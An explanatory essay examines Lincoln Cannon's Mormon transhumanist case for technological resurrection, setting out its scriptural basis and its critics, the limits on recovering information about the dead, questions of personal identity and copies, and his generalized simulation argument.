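# Lincoln Cannon on technological resurrection, simulation and the future of minds

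## Who Lincoln Cannon is and why he thinks people should help raise the dead

Lincoln Cannon is an American technologist and philosopher who argues that people should learn to raise the dead, and that God expects them to. He is the leading advocate of Mormon transhumanism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology ethically to extend human abilities, including lifespan. In *The Mormon Archive's First Ten Thousand Years* (2025), the anthropologist Jon Bialecki reports that most transhumanists are atheists, and that they commonly see religion as a competitor that falsely promises eternal life. Cannon sees religion as an ally. In an interview for Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* (2023), he told the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters that Mormonism is already transhumanist by implication and that Mormons should say so openly.

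Cannon has degrees in philosophy and business and a background in software engineering. His company, Thrivous, sells supplements for cognition and healthy aging. He has published essays since 2005. He co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and served as its president until 2016. He is also a founder and board member of the Christian Transhumanist Association. By Bialecki's account, the Mormon group began with fourteen people, mostly Brigham Young University graduates with degrees in subjects like philosophy, music and linguistics who worked in Utah's technology industry. They met in internet chat rooms, where they came to suspect that God meant people to use engineering to fulfil some of Mormonism's promises about the last days. By 2020 the association had over a thousand members. It has no formal tie to any church.

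Outside his own circle, Cannon is best known for the New God Argument, a case for faith in God that grew out of these ideas. Technological resurrection is the older and more concrete proposal. In *Technological Resurrection*, an index of his essays on the subject, Cannon defines it as using technology to restore a dead person to life. He includes ordinary resuscitation, cryonics (keeping a body at low temperature in the hope of reviving it later) and, far more speculatively, rebuilding a person from the traces they left in the world.

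### Gods with bodies, and rites for the dead

Joseph Smith founded Mormonism in the United States in 1830. Its largest denomination is The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, or LDS Church. Besides the Bible, its members read the Book of Mormon, the Doctrine and Covenants and the Pearl of Great Price as scripture. Much of what sounds strange in Cannon's ideas comes directly from these books.

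Mormons believe that God has a body as tangible as a human one, and that he organized the world from matter and under laws that already existed. Joseph Smith taught that God had not always been God, and he told his followers that they had "got to learn how to be Gods" themselves. Theosis is the doctrine that human beings can and should become like God. Many Christians hold some version of it, but few take it as literally as Mormons do.

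Bodies matter more in Mormonism than in most religions. In *Mormonism Mandates Transhumanism*, Cannon (2017) cites passages saying that spirit is a kind of matter, that the dead experience the loss of their bodies as "bondage", and that full joy requires spirit and body together. Mormons expect nearly everyone, good or bad, to receive an immortal body. Exaltation, which means actually becoming like God, is a further gift that depends on how a person lives and on rites such as baptism.

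Those rites require a body, which is a problem for anyone who died without them. Joseph Smith announced a solution in 1840. A living Mormon is baptized in the name of a dead person, who remains free to accept or refuse the baptism. To do this for everyone, Mormons need everyone's name, so the LDS Church built a large genealogical system. Its free website, FamilySearch, holds some eight billion names and three billion images of old documents, according to Bialecki. A church member picks an ancestor, prints a card with a barcode, and takes it to a temple. The microfilm originals sit behind a 14-ton door inside a granite mountain near Salt Lake City.

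### From a missionary's journal to a duty

Cannon had this idea before his association existed. On 17 October 1995, while he was a missionary in Aix-en-Provence, he wrote in his journal that waiting for prophecies to come true isn't faith, that God won't do for people what they can do for themselves, and that people must therefore find a way to bring back the dead of every generation.

In *We Should Resurrect the Dead*, Cannon (2009) reached the same conclusion starting from a Sunday School lesson on proxy baptism. He valued the rites mainly for their effect on the living, who come to expect salvation for everybody and treat outsiders more generously. He asked whether Mormons who care this much about the dead shouldn't also support research against aging, and after that the work of resurrection itself. He saw no hard limit to what historians, doctors and engineers might do if they kept working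 indefinitely.

In *A Missionary's Practical Faith in Resurrection*, Cannon (2010) published the old journal entry, disowned some of its wording and added a wager. If people are wrong to think resurrection is their job, greater powers will or won't raise the dead regardless. If people are right, nobody rises until people make it happen. Either way, it seems better to try. He ended by half-jokingly blessing the "pelagian heresy", a teaching condemned in the fifth century, which holds that human beings can choose the good without special help from God.

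Bialecki offers an outsider's explanation of why this appeals to Mormons. Joseph Smith ruled that a proxy baptism counts only if a recorder witnesses it and writes it down, and that whatever the recorder writes on earth also stands in heaven. On Bialecki's reading, Mormons came to believe that a proper record makes a fact true rather than merely reporting it. The Mormon transhumanists he interviewed apply this idea to resurrection. They talk about simulating ancestors from DNA and family records, and they seldom worry that the result would be only a likeness. Few secular transhumanists care much about ancestors. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has collected his father's writings, music and DNA to build an artificial version of him, is an exception, but even he has been ambivalent about bringing back his mother. Bialecki explains well why the idea appeals to Mormons, but his account gives no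 reason to believe that a record can become a person, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### Christ raises the dead through people

Cannon's fullest religious case is his 2019 talk to the association's annual conference. Cannon, in *How to Raise the Dead*, builds it in four steps:

1. The writers of scripture promise, repeatedly, that Christ will raise the dead.
2. Jesus, who raised the dead himself, commands his disciples to do it too. Elijah, Elisha, Peter and Paul all did so in the Bible, and Nephi raised his brother in the Book of Mormon.
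3. Trust without action is dead. In this case, Cannon remarks, that is about as literal as it gets: without action the dead stay dead.
4. So Christ will raise the dead through people, who act with means that God provides.

The last step of Cannon's argument depends on the wording of the Book of Mormon, which says God has "prepared a way" for people to escape death. Cannon points out that preparing an escape is different from completing a rescue. He also cites a speech by Captain Moroni, a Book of Mormon general, who asks whether his countrymen expect God to deliver them while they sit on their thrones and ignore the means they already have.

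Cannon then turns to two founders of his church. Joseph Smith taught that in the last days people would transfigure one another, which means making the living immortal without their having to die first. Brigham Young, his successor, taught that resurrection is an ordinance, a rite that immortal people will perform for their dead friends and family. This is Cannon's best evidence, because it comes from the leaders of his own tradition and plainly gives human beings the role of raising the dead.

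In the passage Cannon quotes, Young gives the authority to people who have already "received their bodies again", which fits resurrected priests better than engineers. They receive it from others who hold the keys of resurrection. Andrew Skinner, writing for Brigham Young University's Religious Studies Center, likewise says that Jesus acquired those keys after he rose and could then hand them on. Neither suggests that mortals should try to develop resurrection technology. Cannon makes that connection through a 1995 remark by Howard Hunter, who had recently become president of the LDS Church. Hunter said that God had hastened the development of computers to help with rites for the dead, and that members had glimpsed only a fraction of what such tools could do. But computers help Mormons find names for baptism, and people still perform the rite.

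A Mormon critic asked the association, in effect, why people should struggle to resurrect the dead with science when God has already resurrected people. Cannon (2011), in *Why Should Theists Learn How to Resurrect the Dead?*, answered that the purpose of life is to become like God, and "We cannot learn that which is done for us." In his view, God should therefore do no more than necessary, and should even let people fail. Cannon concedes that this may make no sense to a believer who thinks God doesn't want others to become like him.

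### Why salvation needs a body

A friend at church once asked Cannon why God's plan includes resurrection in the first place. His answer, which Cannon (2018) sets out in *Why Is Resurrection Necessary?*, runs as follows:

1. If happiness is the goal, people need to fulfil desires.
2. Fulfilling desires entails agency, the power to act as a distinct individual.
3. Agency requires a body.
4. Having a body brings the risk of death.
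5. Death diminishes the body and with it agency, and so the capacity for happiness.
6. So the pursuit of happiness requires an opportunity for resurrection, to offset that risk.

He treats fulfilled desire as necessary but not sufficient for happiness, since desires can conflict or undermine one another. Anyone who believes in an immaterial soul that can act and rejoice on its own will reject step 3. Cannon doesn't believe in such a soul. He thinks of spirit as information, and information always needs something physical to hold it.

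God could apparently have created people immortal, but Cannon gives two reasons for making them mortal first. One is that nobody can experience life without some risk of losing it, and he cites Young's teaching that even gods must work to preserve their identity. The other is that a God who is making new gods, with real power and minds of their own, would be wise for security to use mortal life to test whether they can live peaceably with the existing ones, and then repair the damage through resurrection.

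The six steps are a decent argument that death is a loss worth reversing, but they don't cover who should reverse it. For that, Cannon still needs the scriptures or his point about learning by doing.

### Does God alone raise the dead?

Most Christians would say yes. An LDS Church statement quotes its leader Dallin Oaks as teaching that Christ's resurrection assures a literal resurrection for everyone who has ever lived. Evangelicals at The Gospel Coalition place resurrection at Christ's return, with perhaps a rare miracle as a preview. Cannon's biblical precedents are also open to challenge. Jesus was "the first of a new kind of resurrection", as Christianity Today points out, while Lazarus and the others came back to ordinary life, presumably to die again. Church of God International's *Raising the Dead* notes that Jesus gives the command to "raise the dead" in Matthew 10 to his apostles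 in particular, in a verse that some old manuscripts lack.

Cannon anticipates part of this objection and answers that the New Testament also has believers reigning with Christ during the resurrection and judging the world, so the commission must cover more than temporary revivals. This argument is weak, because a judge at the resurrection need not raise anyone. His comparison with missionaries is better. Mormons believe that Christ saves, and Cannon observes that few of them think missionary work contradicts this, because missionaries act in Christ's name. People could likewise raise the dead in Christ's name. Outside Mormonism, the theologian Thomas Jay Oord similarly argues in *Did God Resurrect Jesus Singlehandedly?* that miracles never involve God's action alone. The missionary comparison shows that humans could take part in resurrection, but the claim that God has asked them to still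 depends heavily on how broadly one reads a single verse in Matthew.

### Does Mormonism ask for this?

Cannon has a deductive argument that Mormons are obliged to be transhumanists. Its premises are that God commands people to use the means he prescribes to take part in his work, that science and technology are among those means, and that God's work is to help people attain godhood, which includes a glorified immortal body. Cannon concludes that God commands people to use science and technology to help each other attain such bodies. The most detailed attack on Cannon's views has come from within Mormonism.

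Gregory Smith (2018), a physician, criticized this argument in *What is Mormon Transhumanism?*, written for the Interpreter Foundation, which publishes scholarship on Mormon scripture. He reviewed the version in Cannon (2015), *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, and went through its proof texts one at a time. He argued that Captain Moroni's speech concerns military deliverance, not salvation, because Moroni was demanding help in a war. Cannon cites the ship that an earlier Nephi built to cross the ocean as an example of approved technology, but Nephi says that he did not build it "after the manner of men" and that God showed him how. The compass that guided Nephi's family appeared ready-made outside a tent and worked only while they had faith.

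Gregory Smith's best point is that God's approval of some technology doesn't tell people which technology to use, or for what. Poison, for example, is technology. The argument works only if God wants people to use science to raise the dead, which is the point in dispute. Smith's objection also weakens Cannon's wager, which assumes that people lose little by trying. If the project is impossible or unwelcome to God, Smith says, it wastes money and talent that could meet many other needs.

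Smith is less convincing when he calls immortality "a done deal" that needs no human action. God could guarantee a result and still have people carry it out, and Young seems to have believed this. Smith also objects that Cannon's scheme leaves a Bronze Age herdsman with nothing to contribute. The 2019 talk contains a partial answer, though Cannon didn't present it as one: people who told stories about their dead, or drew them, were starting the record that later historians would improve.

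Cannon replied in the comments with two sentences, calling the article a mischaracterization and sending readers to the original paper. Another reader asked him to explain, but the thread contains no further reply from him. Cannon (2024) later responded, in *Mormon Transhumanism and the Church*, to twelve objections he had heard from church members. He answers the objection that only God saves by saying that people accept grace and contribute effort, as partners. He answers the charge of hubris by saying that the sin lies in raising oneself above God, and that raising one another is what Christ did. These are reasonable replies to the general worry, but they don't address Gregory Smith's arguments about Nephi's ship and Moroni's war.

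### Longer life or a different life?

Ted Peters makes a different complaint in *Radical Life Extension?* (2024), a column for the religion website Patheos. He reads the expulsion from Eden as a mercy, because if Adam and Eve had eaten from the Tree of Life, they would have lived forever in their sin, with no way out of betrayal and suffering. In his view, technology that abolished death but not sin would leave us in the condition God spared them. He reads the New Testament as promising that the old life really ends and God raises a healed person into a healed cosmos.

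Cannon accepts some of this. He warns that humanity will destroy itself unless compassion governs its technology. In *Beyond Disappointing Dreams of Sectarian Eschatology*, a reply to the Catholic bioethicist Michael Baggot, Cannon (2024) agrees that many transhumanists neglect grace and calls theosis the most powerful doctrine in Christianity. He and Peters disagree about how grace arrives. Peters thinks every invention can bless or kill, and that only divine grace can free us from that ambiguity. Cannon thinks grace consists partly of inventions, and that believers have a duty to use them.

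Russian Christians had this argument a century earlier. Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian, held that humanity's "common task" was to resurrect all its ancestors by science and settle them on other planets. Cannon calls him arguably a proto-transhumanist, and uses the same phrase when he urges people to adopt resurrection as "a common task of humanity". Travis Dumsday (2020) explains Fedorov's reasoning in *Sergius Bulgakov's Critique of N. F. Fedorov's Technologized Resurrection*. Fedorov believed that death was not part of God's original design, and that only a project this large could absorb the energy people spend on war. In his view, the general resurrection didn't follow straight after Christ's because it has to be humanity's own conscious work.

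Sergius Bulgakov, an Orthodox theologian who admired Fedorov, replied in 1917. He argued that a human being is a spirit joined to a body, and that no machine can call the spirit back. Only God can, and he will return it to a transfigured body, so repairing the old one is pointless. At best, Fedorov's plan would give the dead more of the same life, as Lazarus got. Bulgakov also thought that humanity, under this plan, would be carrying out God's will while relying on God as little as possible.

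Cannon comes closest to an answer in his reply to Baggot, where he dismisses the immaterial soul and a supernatural heaven as escapist and embraces materialism. If there is no immaterial spirit, nobody has to call it back. Bulgakov had anticipated this argument. He wrote that even if a materialist gathered every atom of his dead father and revived the body with all its memories, the result would be a "counterfeit", a perfect copy, and the father would still be dead. Mormon doctrine offers a middle position, in which the spirit is made of very fine matter that leaves at death and later returns. Gregory Smith takes this position and adds that mortals can't detect such matter, let alone copy it into a computer. Because Cannon has decided that spirit is information, he has to show that a good enough reconstruction of a person would be that person.

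## Rebuilding a dead person from records, and whether it would be the same person

Even if God wants people to raise the dead, they may never be able to. In *Sorenson Molecular Genealogy and the Resurrection*, Cannon (2008) wrote about a foundation that collected volunteers' DNA to trace humanity's ancestry. He hoped that people would one day gather enough data about their ancestors to restore them to life, but admitted he couldn't prove that anyone would be able to work back from effects to causes in that much detail. He has since proposed two thought experiments that make the idea more concrete.

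Cannon (2010), in *Resurrection is the Natural Consequence of Genealogy*, starts with ordinary historians:

1. A historian makes a basic representation of a dead person.
2. Another historian improves it by adding detail.
3. Other historians repeat step 2 indefinitely.

People have been doing the first two for thousands of years. Cannon argues that if the third is possible, historians must eventually produce a representation that nobody can tell apart from the person, and that the person has then risen from the dead. Either such resurrection is possible, he says, or there is a hard limit to how much detail historians can ever recover about the dead.

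A year later he replaced the long line of historians with a single posthuman historian. In *Quantum Archeology and the Resurrected You*, Cannon (2011) imagines her sampling a large part of her present and tracing effects back to causes until she knows a part of her past as precisely as she wants. She then generates a new you, who differs from the present you no more than you differ from yourself yesterday. Her method is quantum archaeology, a hypothetical way of computing past states of the world, including dead people, from traces left in the present. Cannon acknowledges that the thought experiment assumes every aspect of your identity leaves such traces, and that no part of you is immaterial or impossible to reproduce.

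*Technological Resurrection Concepts From Fedorov to Quantum Archeology* (Prisco, 2015) connects the idea of rebuilding the dead with Fedorov's plan to gather their scattered particles. It also connects the idea with a novel by Stephen Baxter and Arthur C. Clarke in which scientists look into the past through tiny wormholes and copy people out of it. Cannon's historian instead relies on inference alone.

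Cannon's either/or is fair, but it gives no reason to expect the better outcome. Historians could repeat step 2 forever without reaching it, because rereading the same parish register eventually reveals little that earlier readers missed. They can also add detail without making the account more accurate, as novelists do.

### Keeping the brain

Starting from a preserved brain would be much easier, and Cannon supports that too. In *My Funeral (God Forbid)*, Cannon (2018) describes two hopes behind cryonics, that future doctors might repair the frozen body and cure whatever killed it, or that they might use the preserved brain as a source of information for building a new body. Companies sell preservation now, but revival is hypothetical. Bialecki reports that scientists who preserve tissue at low temperatures still tend to shun cryonics, partly because freezing almost always damages cells.

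Cannon also defends cryonics on religious grounds. *7 Reasons Cryonics Is Compatible with Mormonism* (Cannon, 2015) notes that the LDS Church has no official position on it and leaves families to judge which means of prolonging life are reasonable. But Cannon concedes that cryonics could speed up only part of the work of raising everyone, because hardly any of the dead are frozen. According to *Project Lazarus*, by his Mormon Transhumanist Association, the association raised $200,000 in 2026 for twenty options on discounted preservation by Nectome, a company that fixes the brain with chemicals. The cheapest route costs a member $110,000 in donations, and it works only for people who know they are dying and can travel to Oregon.

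Mind uploading means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it on other hardware. In *6 Reasons You Might Upload Yourself Into a Computer*, Cannon (2010) defends its feasibility mostly by pointing to trends in computing. In *Mormon Bodies and Mind Uploading*, Cannon (2015) argues that an uploaded mind, like any other information, would always have a body, though a different one. This is his answer to Mormons who might dislike uploading because they prize bodies. The theologian Victoria Lorrimar, in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition*, objects that people think through their bodies, even in the metaphors they use. Cannon agrees that a mind is meaningless without a body and surroundings, so they disagree about whether an artificial body would be enough.

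In *Classification of Technological Approaches to the Revival of the Dead*, Turchin and Chernyakov give cryonics the best chance of working because it needs the fewest assumptions, and they rank reconstruction from a person's traces second. They also use a stricter definition of death than doctors do, the information-theoretic one, under which a person is dead only once no future technology could extract their personality from what remains of the brain. Nearly everyone who has ever died is dead in this sense, unless the information survives somewhere else.

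### Where the information goes

Cannon can take some encouragement from physics. *Quantum Theory, namely the pure and reversible theory of information* (2012) states that under quantum theory, information "can never be destroyed but can only be discarded". *Quantum Information and the Mind-Body Problem* (2021) bases the same conclusion on several theorems, including the no-hiding theorem, which implies that information missing from one place has moved to another part of the environment. If someone burns a diary, its contents persist in the exact state of the ash, the smoke and the light from the fire.

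This holds only if quantum theory is correct at every scale. In objective collapse theories, quantum states sometimes jump to one outcome and erase the alternatives, which destroys the information. *Quantum Information and the Mind-Body Problem* counts this against such theories but allows that they may be true.

Getting the information back is much harder. A system scrambles information when it spreads it so widely among many particles that no local measurement can find it. *Recovery of Damaged Information and the Out-of-Time-Ordered Correlators* (2020) describes how to undo this in a quantum processor. Alice scrambles her data, Bob damages it by measuring part of the system, and Alice still recovers the useful part by running the process backward. This works because Alice controls the processor, whereas nobody controls the air and soil around an eighteenth-century grave. The light that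 left Earth on the day of the funeral is also out of reach, because it is now more than two hundred light years away and nothing can catch up with it.

There may also be limits in controlled systems. *Universal limitation of quantum information recovery* (2021) shows that conservation laws, such as the conservation of energy, rule out perfect recovery from some kinds of scrambling. This matters less to Cannon, whose historian wants only a chosen degree of precision, but she still has to collect the data she calculates from. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Quantum Archaeology* describes the proposal as a horizon, not a research program, and acknowledges that the information may be permanently dispersed.

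### What a parish register leaves out

Without quantum archaeology, historians have only records, and most records contain little information. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so each bit can at best halve the number of candidates. A record of *n* bits can therefore distinguish at most 2ⁿ possible people.

If a woman named Ann is known only from a 200-character baptism entry of 1751, that record takes up 1,600 bits as ordinary computer text. Estimates of the information in a brain are far larger, though they vary widely. *On human nanoscale synaptome* calculates that a model of every synapse, the junctions between nerve cells, would fill roughly 4 to 20 petabytes, or at least 3 × 10¹⁶ bits. *Artificial Stupidity* gets a much lower figure, 10¹⁴ bits, by assuming one bit per synapse. Even that lower figure allows 2 to the power of 100,000,000,000,000 possible brain states. If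 all were equally likely and each bit of the entry halved the number of possibilities, 2 to the power of 99,999,999,998,400 would remain.

That overstates the difficulty somewhat, because most of those states don't belong to any possible human being. Historians know a great deal about brains in general and about English villages in 1751, but they can't learn from this what Ann knew that her sister didn't.

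Identifying someone takes far less information than rebuilding them. Bialecki notes that each ancestor in the Mormon database has a seven-character code of letters and digits, which is about 36 bits. That is enough to label 78 billion people, but it records nothing about what any of them remembered. Wayfare's *Celestial Forensics* makes a hopeful case from the data that modern people leave behind, such as their gait, their pauses and the way they build sentences, which together are "unmistakably you". But these data may only identify a person, as a fingerprint does, without containing enough to rebuild them.

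The best real example of working back from effects to causes comes from Ancestry.com. Bialecki describes how the company used descendants' DNA and family trees to reconstruct partial genomes of people who lived in the nineteenth century, without a sample from any of them. This achieves a small part of what Cannon hopes for. But people don't inherit their ancestors' memories, so the same method couldn't recover Ann's.

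### How much detail is enough?

Cannon replies that nobody needs most of this detail. His standard is psychosocial sufficiency, which means enough detail to sustain a person's identity for that person and their community. Historians could leave out the location of a person's gut bacteria, for example. In his 2019 talk, Cannon says that people have only ever known a tiny fraction of the information in their world, and have cared about even less. He made a similar point in *Review of Your Digital Afterlives by Eric Steinhart*, Cannon (2016), arguing that even if bodies were infinitely complex, there might be a level of detail below which nobody had any reason to care.

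Cannon is right not to require a perfect reconstruction, since people forget most of their lives, misremember much of the rest, and remain themselves. But even if only a millionth of the information in Ann's brain matters to who she is, that is still 100 million bits on the lower estimate, more than 60,000 times what the register contains.

A more serious problem is that psychosocial sufficiency doesn't distinguish real memories from invented ones. Everybody who could have recognized Ann is dead, so nobody would notice if the historians got her laugh wrong. The woman they made would believe she was Ann, because they would have given her Ann's name and a childhood. She would pass both halves of Cannon's test even if they had made the childhood up. For anyone beyond living memory, then, the standard does require only a convincing likeness, not the same person.

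*Meet LincGPT* (Cannon, 2024) introduces a modest likeness of Cannon, a chatbot trained on all his public writings since 2000. He offers it for discussing his favorite subjects, and a reader could find it entirely convincing on those without thinking that the chatbot had ever been a missionary in France. Cannon could fix his standard by requiring that the important details be true as well as sufficient, but he would then need the lost information after all. His 2019 talk does ask for accuracy as well as detail.

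### Mike Perry's guesswork

Mike Perry, a computer scientist who began working at the cryonics organization Alcor in 1987, tried to do without it. Perry, in *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead*, a talk to Cannon's association, doubted that anyone could retrace the past atom by atom, given the uncertainty that quantum mechanics puts on measurement. He proposed "parallel recreation" instead:

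1. Accept that some information about the dead is gone.
2. Create people whose memories contradict no surviving record and agree with one another's, and fill the gaps by informed guesswork.
3. Assume a multiverse, a collection of universes in which every finite history happens over and over in all its variations. Each person created this way then matches somebody who really lived.
4. Assume also that a person is information, and so exists wherever there is an exact copy. The new person is then an authentic version of the one who died.

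Perry illustrated this with a coin. If someone tosses it, erases the result before anyone looks, and tosses it again, the second toss may land differently, but across the multiverse both tosses produce both results. He wanted to bring back his parents in this way, starting from records such as their 1946 wedding picture.

Perry's proposal is consistent with the arithmetic, unlike Cannon's genealogy experiment. But it depends heavily on steps 3 and 4, which Perry offered as one view of reality that fits the facts, while allowing that others might fit as well. If he was right about the multiverse, some universe already contains his mother, restored to life with every memory intact. The project would give him her company in this universe, which he might well have wanted, but she would already have been saved without it. If the project's guesses gave her a different first love from the one she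 had, Perry would have to call the resulting woman authentic too.

Perry regarded all this as a fallback and preferred cryonics, partly because he hoped to come back early enough to help resurrect others. He died in a road accident in April 2026. In *In Memory of Mike Perry*, Cannon (2026) recalls seeing him at a retreat the weekend before and reports that he is now preserved at Alcor.

### Sleep, surgery and death

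Even if the information survived and the rebuilt Ann had all of Ann's real memories, Bulgakov would have called her a counterfeit. Cannon disagrees because he believes that a person is a pattern of information, and that restoring the pattern to something that can support consciousness restores the person.

He defends this mainly by comparison with ordinary life, in which the body constantly replaces parts of itself and people lose consciousness every night. He argues that people who wake from full anesthesia think they are still themselves, so they should be comfortable with resurrection. In *Cryonics and Transhumanism Are Hope for Life*, Cannon (2018) responds to the neuroscientist Michael Hendricks, who had called the promise of coming back to life "snake oil". Cannon replies that the real snake oil is the idea of a self made of persistent atoms, and he puts his hope in an "intermittent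 dynamic self".

These comparisons show that a person can survive without constant awareness and without keeping the same atoms. But a sleeping brain keeps its connections and wakes itself up, and a body that gradually replaces its material keeps its organization throughout. Ann's case lacks this continuity because her brain rotted more than two centuries ago.

*Killed by Bad Philosophy* extends the comparison with a story about a patient who needs surgery for a bulging artery in the brain. The operation would stop all brain activity for an hour. He decides that nobody could come back from that, refuses, and dies when the artery bursts. He wrongly assumed that a self needs continuous brain activity. The story is a good argument for cryonics, if the freezing preserves the brain's structure, but a much weaker one for rebuilding Ann, who has no structure left to restart.

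Cannon could reasonably reply that the sleeping brain matters because it stores the pattern, so another way of storing it should work as well. Materialists disagree about this, and no experiment can currently settle it. Turchin and Chernyakov distinguish informational identity, the measurable similarity of two minds, from observer identity, which concerns whether an exact copy of me would be me. They say nobody can currently measure observer identity. Cannon adds that "you wouldn't know the difference". That is true, but it would also be true of a new person with Ann's memories.

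Some Mormon transhumanists still seem attached to the old body. Several told Bialecki that a body rebuilt from a frozen one would probably include some of the original material. They saw no technical need for this and wanted it only for a sense of continuity.

### Two Anns

If historians can make one Ann from her pattern, they can make two. They can't both be the original Ann, because then they would be the same person as each other, and two women in different rooms are two people. It also seems arbitrary to say that only one of them is Ann.

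Cannon accepts that quantum archaeology could produce millions of copies of you. He says each would be you at the moment it was made, and their identities would diverge from then on. He isn't sure this would be bad, but he sees room for abuse and suggests laws to protect uniqueness and people's control of their own identity. His claim that each copy would be you can't be right if it means strict identity, because distinct copies can't all be identical to one person. His review of Steinhart, a philosopher who treats a life as a sequence of momentary stages, suggests a better version. Cannon agrees that no stage is identical to the next, and says he can identify with the whole sequence. Two copies would then be two sequences that share their early stages and later diverge.

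The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a more radical answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined surgeons moving each half of a person's brain into a new body, so that two people wake up with the same memories and character. The original person can't be both of them. But Parfit argued that this is hardly as bad as dying, because both people keep everything worth having in ordinary survival. He concluded that what matters is the connection of later experiences to earlier ones through memory, intention and character, rather than identity.

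Cannon could adopt almost all of Parfit's view, and it would remove much of the worry about copies. But Parfit still required that the earlier life cause the later memories, though he didn't much mind how. A historian who recovers Ann's memories from real traces meets this condition because Ann's life produced the traces, but one who fills the gaps with guesses does not, even if the resulting woman is happy.

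### A matter of degree

In 2026 Cannon moved closer to Parfit, who also thought that these connections could be stronger or weaker. In *Finding Ourselves Making*, Cannon (2026) rejects the idea that the self is a kernel that either persists whole or perishes. He argues that identity is organization and "admits of more and less", so a mind can lose some of its organization and still exist.

Cannon (2026) laid the groundwork for this argument a few days earlier in *The Veil Is Individuation*. Mormons usually understand the veil as forgetting one's life before birth, but he reinterprets it as the process by which people become separate from God. He thinks the separation is good because love requires someone else to love. In his view, people can end it by dissolving as individuals, which he calls spiritual death, or by joining God and one another in a union that keeps each identity intact. He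 warns that technology for linking minds directly could lead to either.

This helps with incomplete reconstructions. If historians recover a tenth of what made Ann who she was, Cannon can say the result is Ann to some extent, without having to decide whether she is Ann or not. That may satisfy a descendant who wants to meet her, but it would be less comforting to Ann on her deathbed, when she presumably wanted to know whether she would wake up.

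Cannon also describes identity as reputation, by which he means what observers, including the person, have gathered about someone over time under a consistent identifier. This seems to give genealogy a part in preserving people, since records are what observers leave behind. But he follows Brigham Young in calling the character others give us "only a shadow", and says it becomes recognition only when it connects to an organization that persists. Ann's organization ended in the grave, so a woman built from her baptism entry would be a shadow by Cannon's standard, unless someone can recover that organization from the physical traces Ann left.

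## Whether an earlier civilization created our world

Historians who rebuilt Ann from guesswork would not bring her back, but the woman they made might be as conscious as anyone else. So if our descendants make enough conscious models of their ancestors, most people who seem to live in our century will be living inside a model, and we may be among them.

Cannon explained the idea in two essays for people who research their family trees. *Future Technology for Family History Simulations* (Cannon, 2013) started from Moore's Law, the trend for the computing capacity a dollar buys to double every couple of years or faster. The computer that guided Apollo astronauts to the moon in 1969 cost $150,000. By 2013, a $150 phone could store about a million times as much data and process it about a thousand times as fast. Cannon wrote that if the trend continued, within a century $150 would buy more computing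 capacity than all human brains combined. People might then explore their family history by walking around in a simulation of it, among characters generated from family trees, photos, journals and DNA.

The sequel, *Are We Living in a Family History Simulation?* (Cannon, 2013), imagines two friends using version 42 of FamilyHistory.com to watch their ancestors. One asks whether they are in a simulation themselves. She reasons that the site probably runs at least a million simulations, each with billions of people who experience their world as the friends experience theirs. That makes about eight quadrillion artificial people and eight billion natural ones, so the odds of being natural are one in a million at best.

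None of these models would need Ann's real memories. A version of her with an invented childhood would still add one to the count if she were conscious. Cannon acknowledged that we might never make such models, because we could destroy ourselves first, live under a government that forbids them, or find that a simulation can't contain a conscious mind.

### Bostrom's three possibilities

The friend's reasoning is a popular version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Simulation Argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these statements is true:

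1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to become "posthuman", with most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run many simulations of their ancestors.
3. Almost everybody with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

If the first two are false, some civilizations run simulations, and each can run so many that simulated people vastly outnumber everybody else. Bostrom estimated that simulating every human mind in history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a planet could perform about 10⁴² operations a second, so it could run the simulation in one second using less than a millionth of its capacity. He assumed that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced a brain's workings in enough detail.

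Bostrom used a principle of indifference to get from the third statement to a belief about ourselves. Suppose 30 percent of people carry a harmless stretch of DNA and you haven't been tested for it. Your credence that you carry it (how strongly you believe it, from 0 to 1) should be 0.3. Likewise, if nearly everybody with experiences like yours lives in a simulation, and you have no evidence about your own case, your credence that you live in one should be close to 1.

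Bostrom doesn't claim to know which of the three statements is true. In 2003 he thought it sensible to divide credence roughly evenly among them. Harris reports in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that Bostrom has put the chance that we live in a simulation at about 20 percent.

### Planets and universes

Cannon prefers the term "computed world", because "simulated" suggests that the world is less real than the one containing the computer. He also noticed that the argument doesn't depend on computers. *Generalized Simulation Argument* (Cannon, 2008) applies it to terraforming, meaning engineering a planet and seeding it with life, and to "cosmoforming", which does the same with a whole universe. His general version is that either we almost certainly live in a created world, or we will almost certainly never create many worlds like our own. He checked with Bostrom that the argument could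 be extended in this way.

Cannon stresses that this proves only that at least one half is true, and both may be. For example, somebody could have made our world, and we could still die out next century. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) describes another way both could be true. Simulators with limited resources might stop their simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, and then most civilizations would live in simulations without ever running any.

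Cannon now reserves the name Creation Argument for a bolder version, which adds two assumptions. One is that we won't become extinct before we evolve into a superhuman civilization, one far beyond human intelligence and power. The other is that such a civilization would probably create many worlds that repeat its own evolutionary history. His reasons for assuming this are practical: people who trust in such a future will work for it, and so make it more likely. That seems right about the future, but our work can't change whether somebody made our world, and our success would only be evidence that somebody did.

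### The formula

Cannon (2025), in *Bayesian Generalized Simulation Argument and Calculator*, turns all this into mathematics. In plain symbols, his final formula is:

**fraction created = oscw / (oscw + 1)**

- *o* is the fraction of worlds that became human before ours.
- *s* is the share of those that become superhuman.
- *c* is the share of superhuman worlds that choose to create human worlds.
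- *w* is the average number of worlds that each of these creates.

The product *oscw* is the average number of created worlds for each uncreated one, and the 1 in the formula stands for the uncreated world. Cannon assumes that human worlds have the same population on average, so the fraction of worlds is also the fraction of people.

As an example with invented numbers, not Cannon's, suppose that one world in ten becomes superhuman, one in ten of those creates worlds, and each creator makes a thousand. If *o* is 1, then *oscw* is 10 and the fraction of worlds that are created is 10/11, or about 0.91. If *o* is 0.001, then *oscw* is 0.01 and the fraction falls to about 0.01.

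The first case also shows how both halves of the either/or can be true. Cannon sets our credence in doom at 1 − *s*, which is 0.9 here, and our credence that we will become superhuman but abstain from creating worlds at *s*(1 − *c*), which is 0.09. That leaves a 1 percent chance that we ever create a world, even though somebody else almost certainly created ours.
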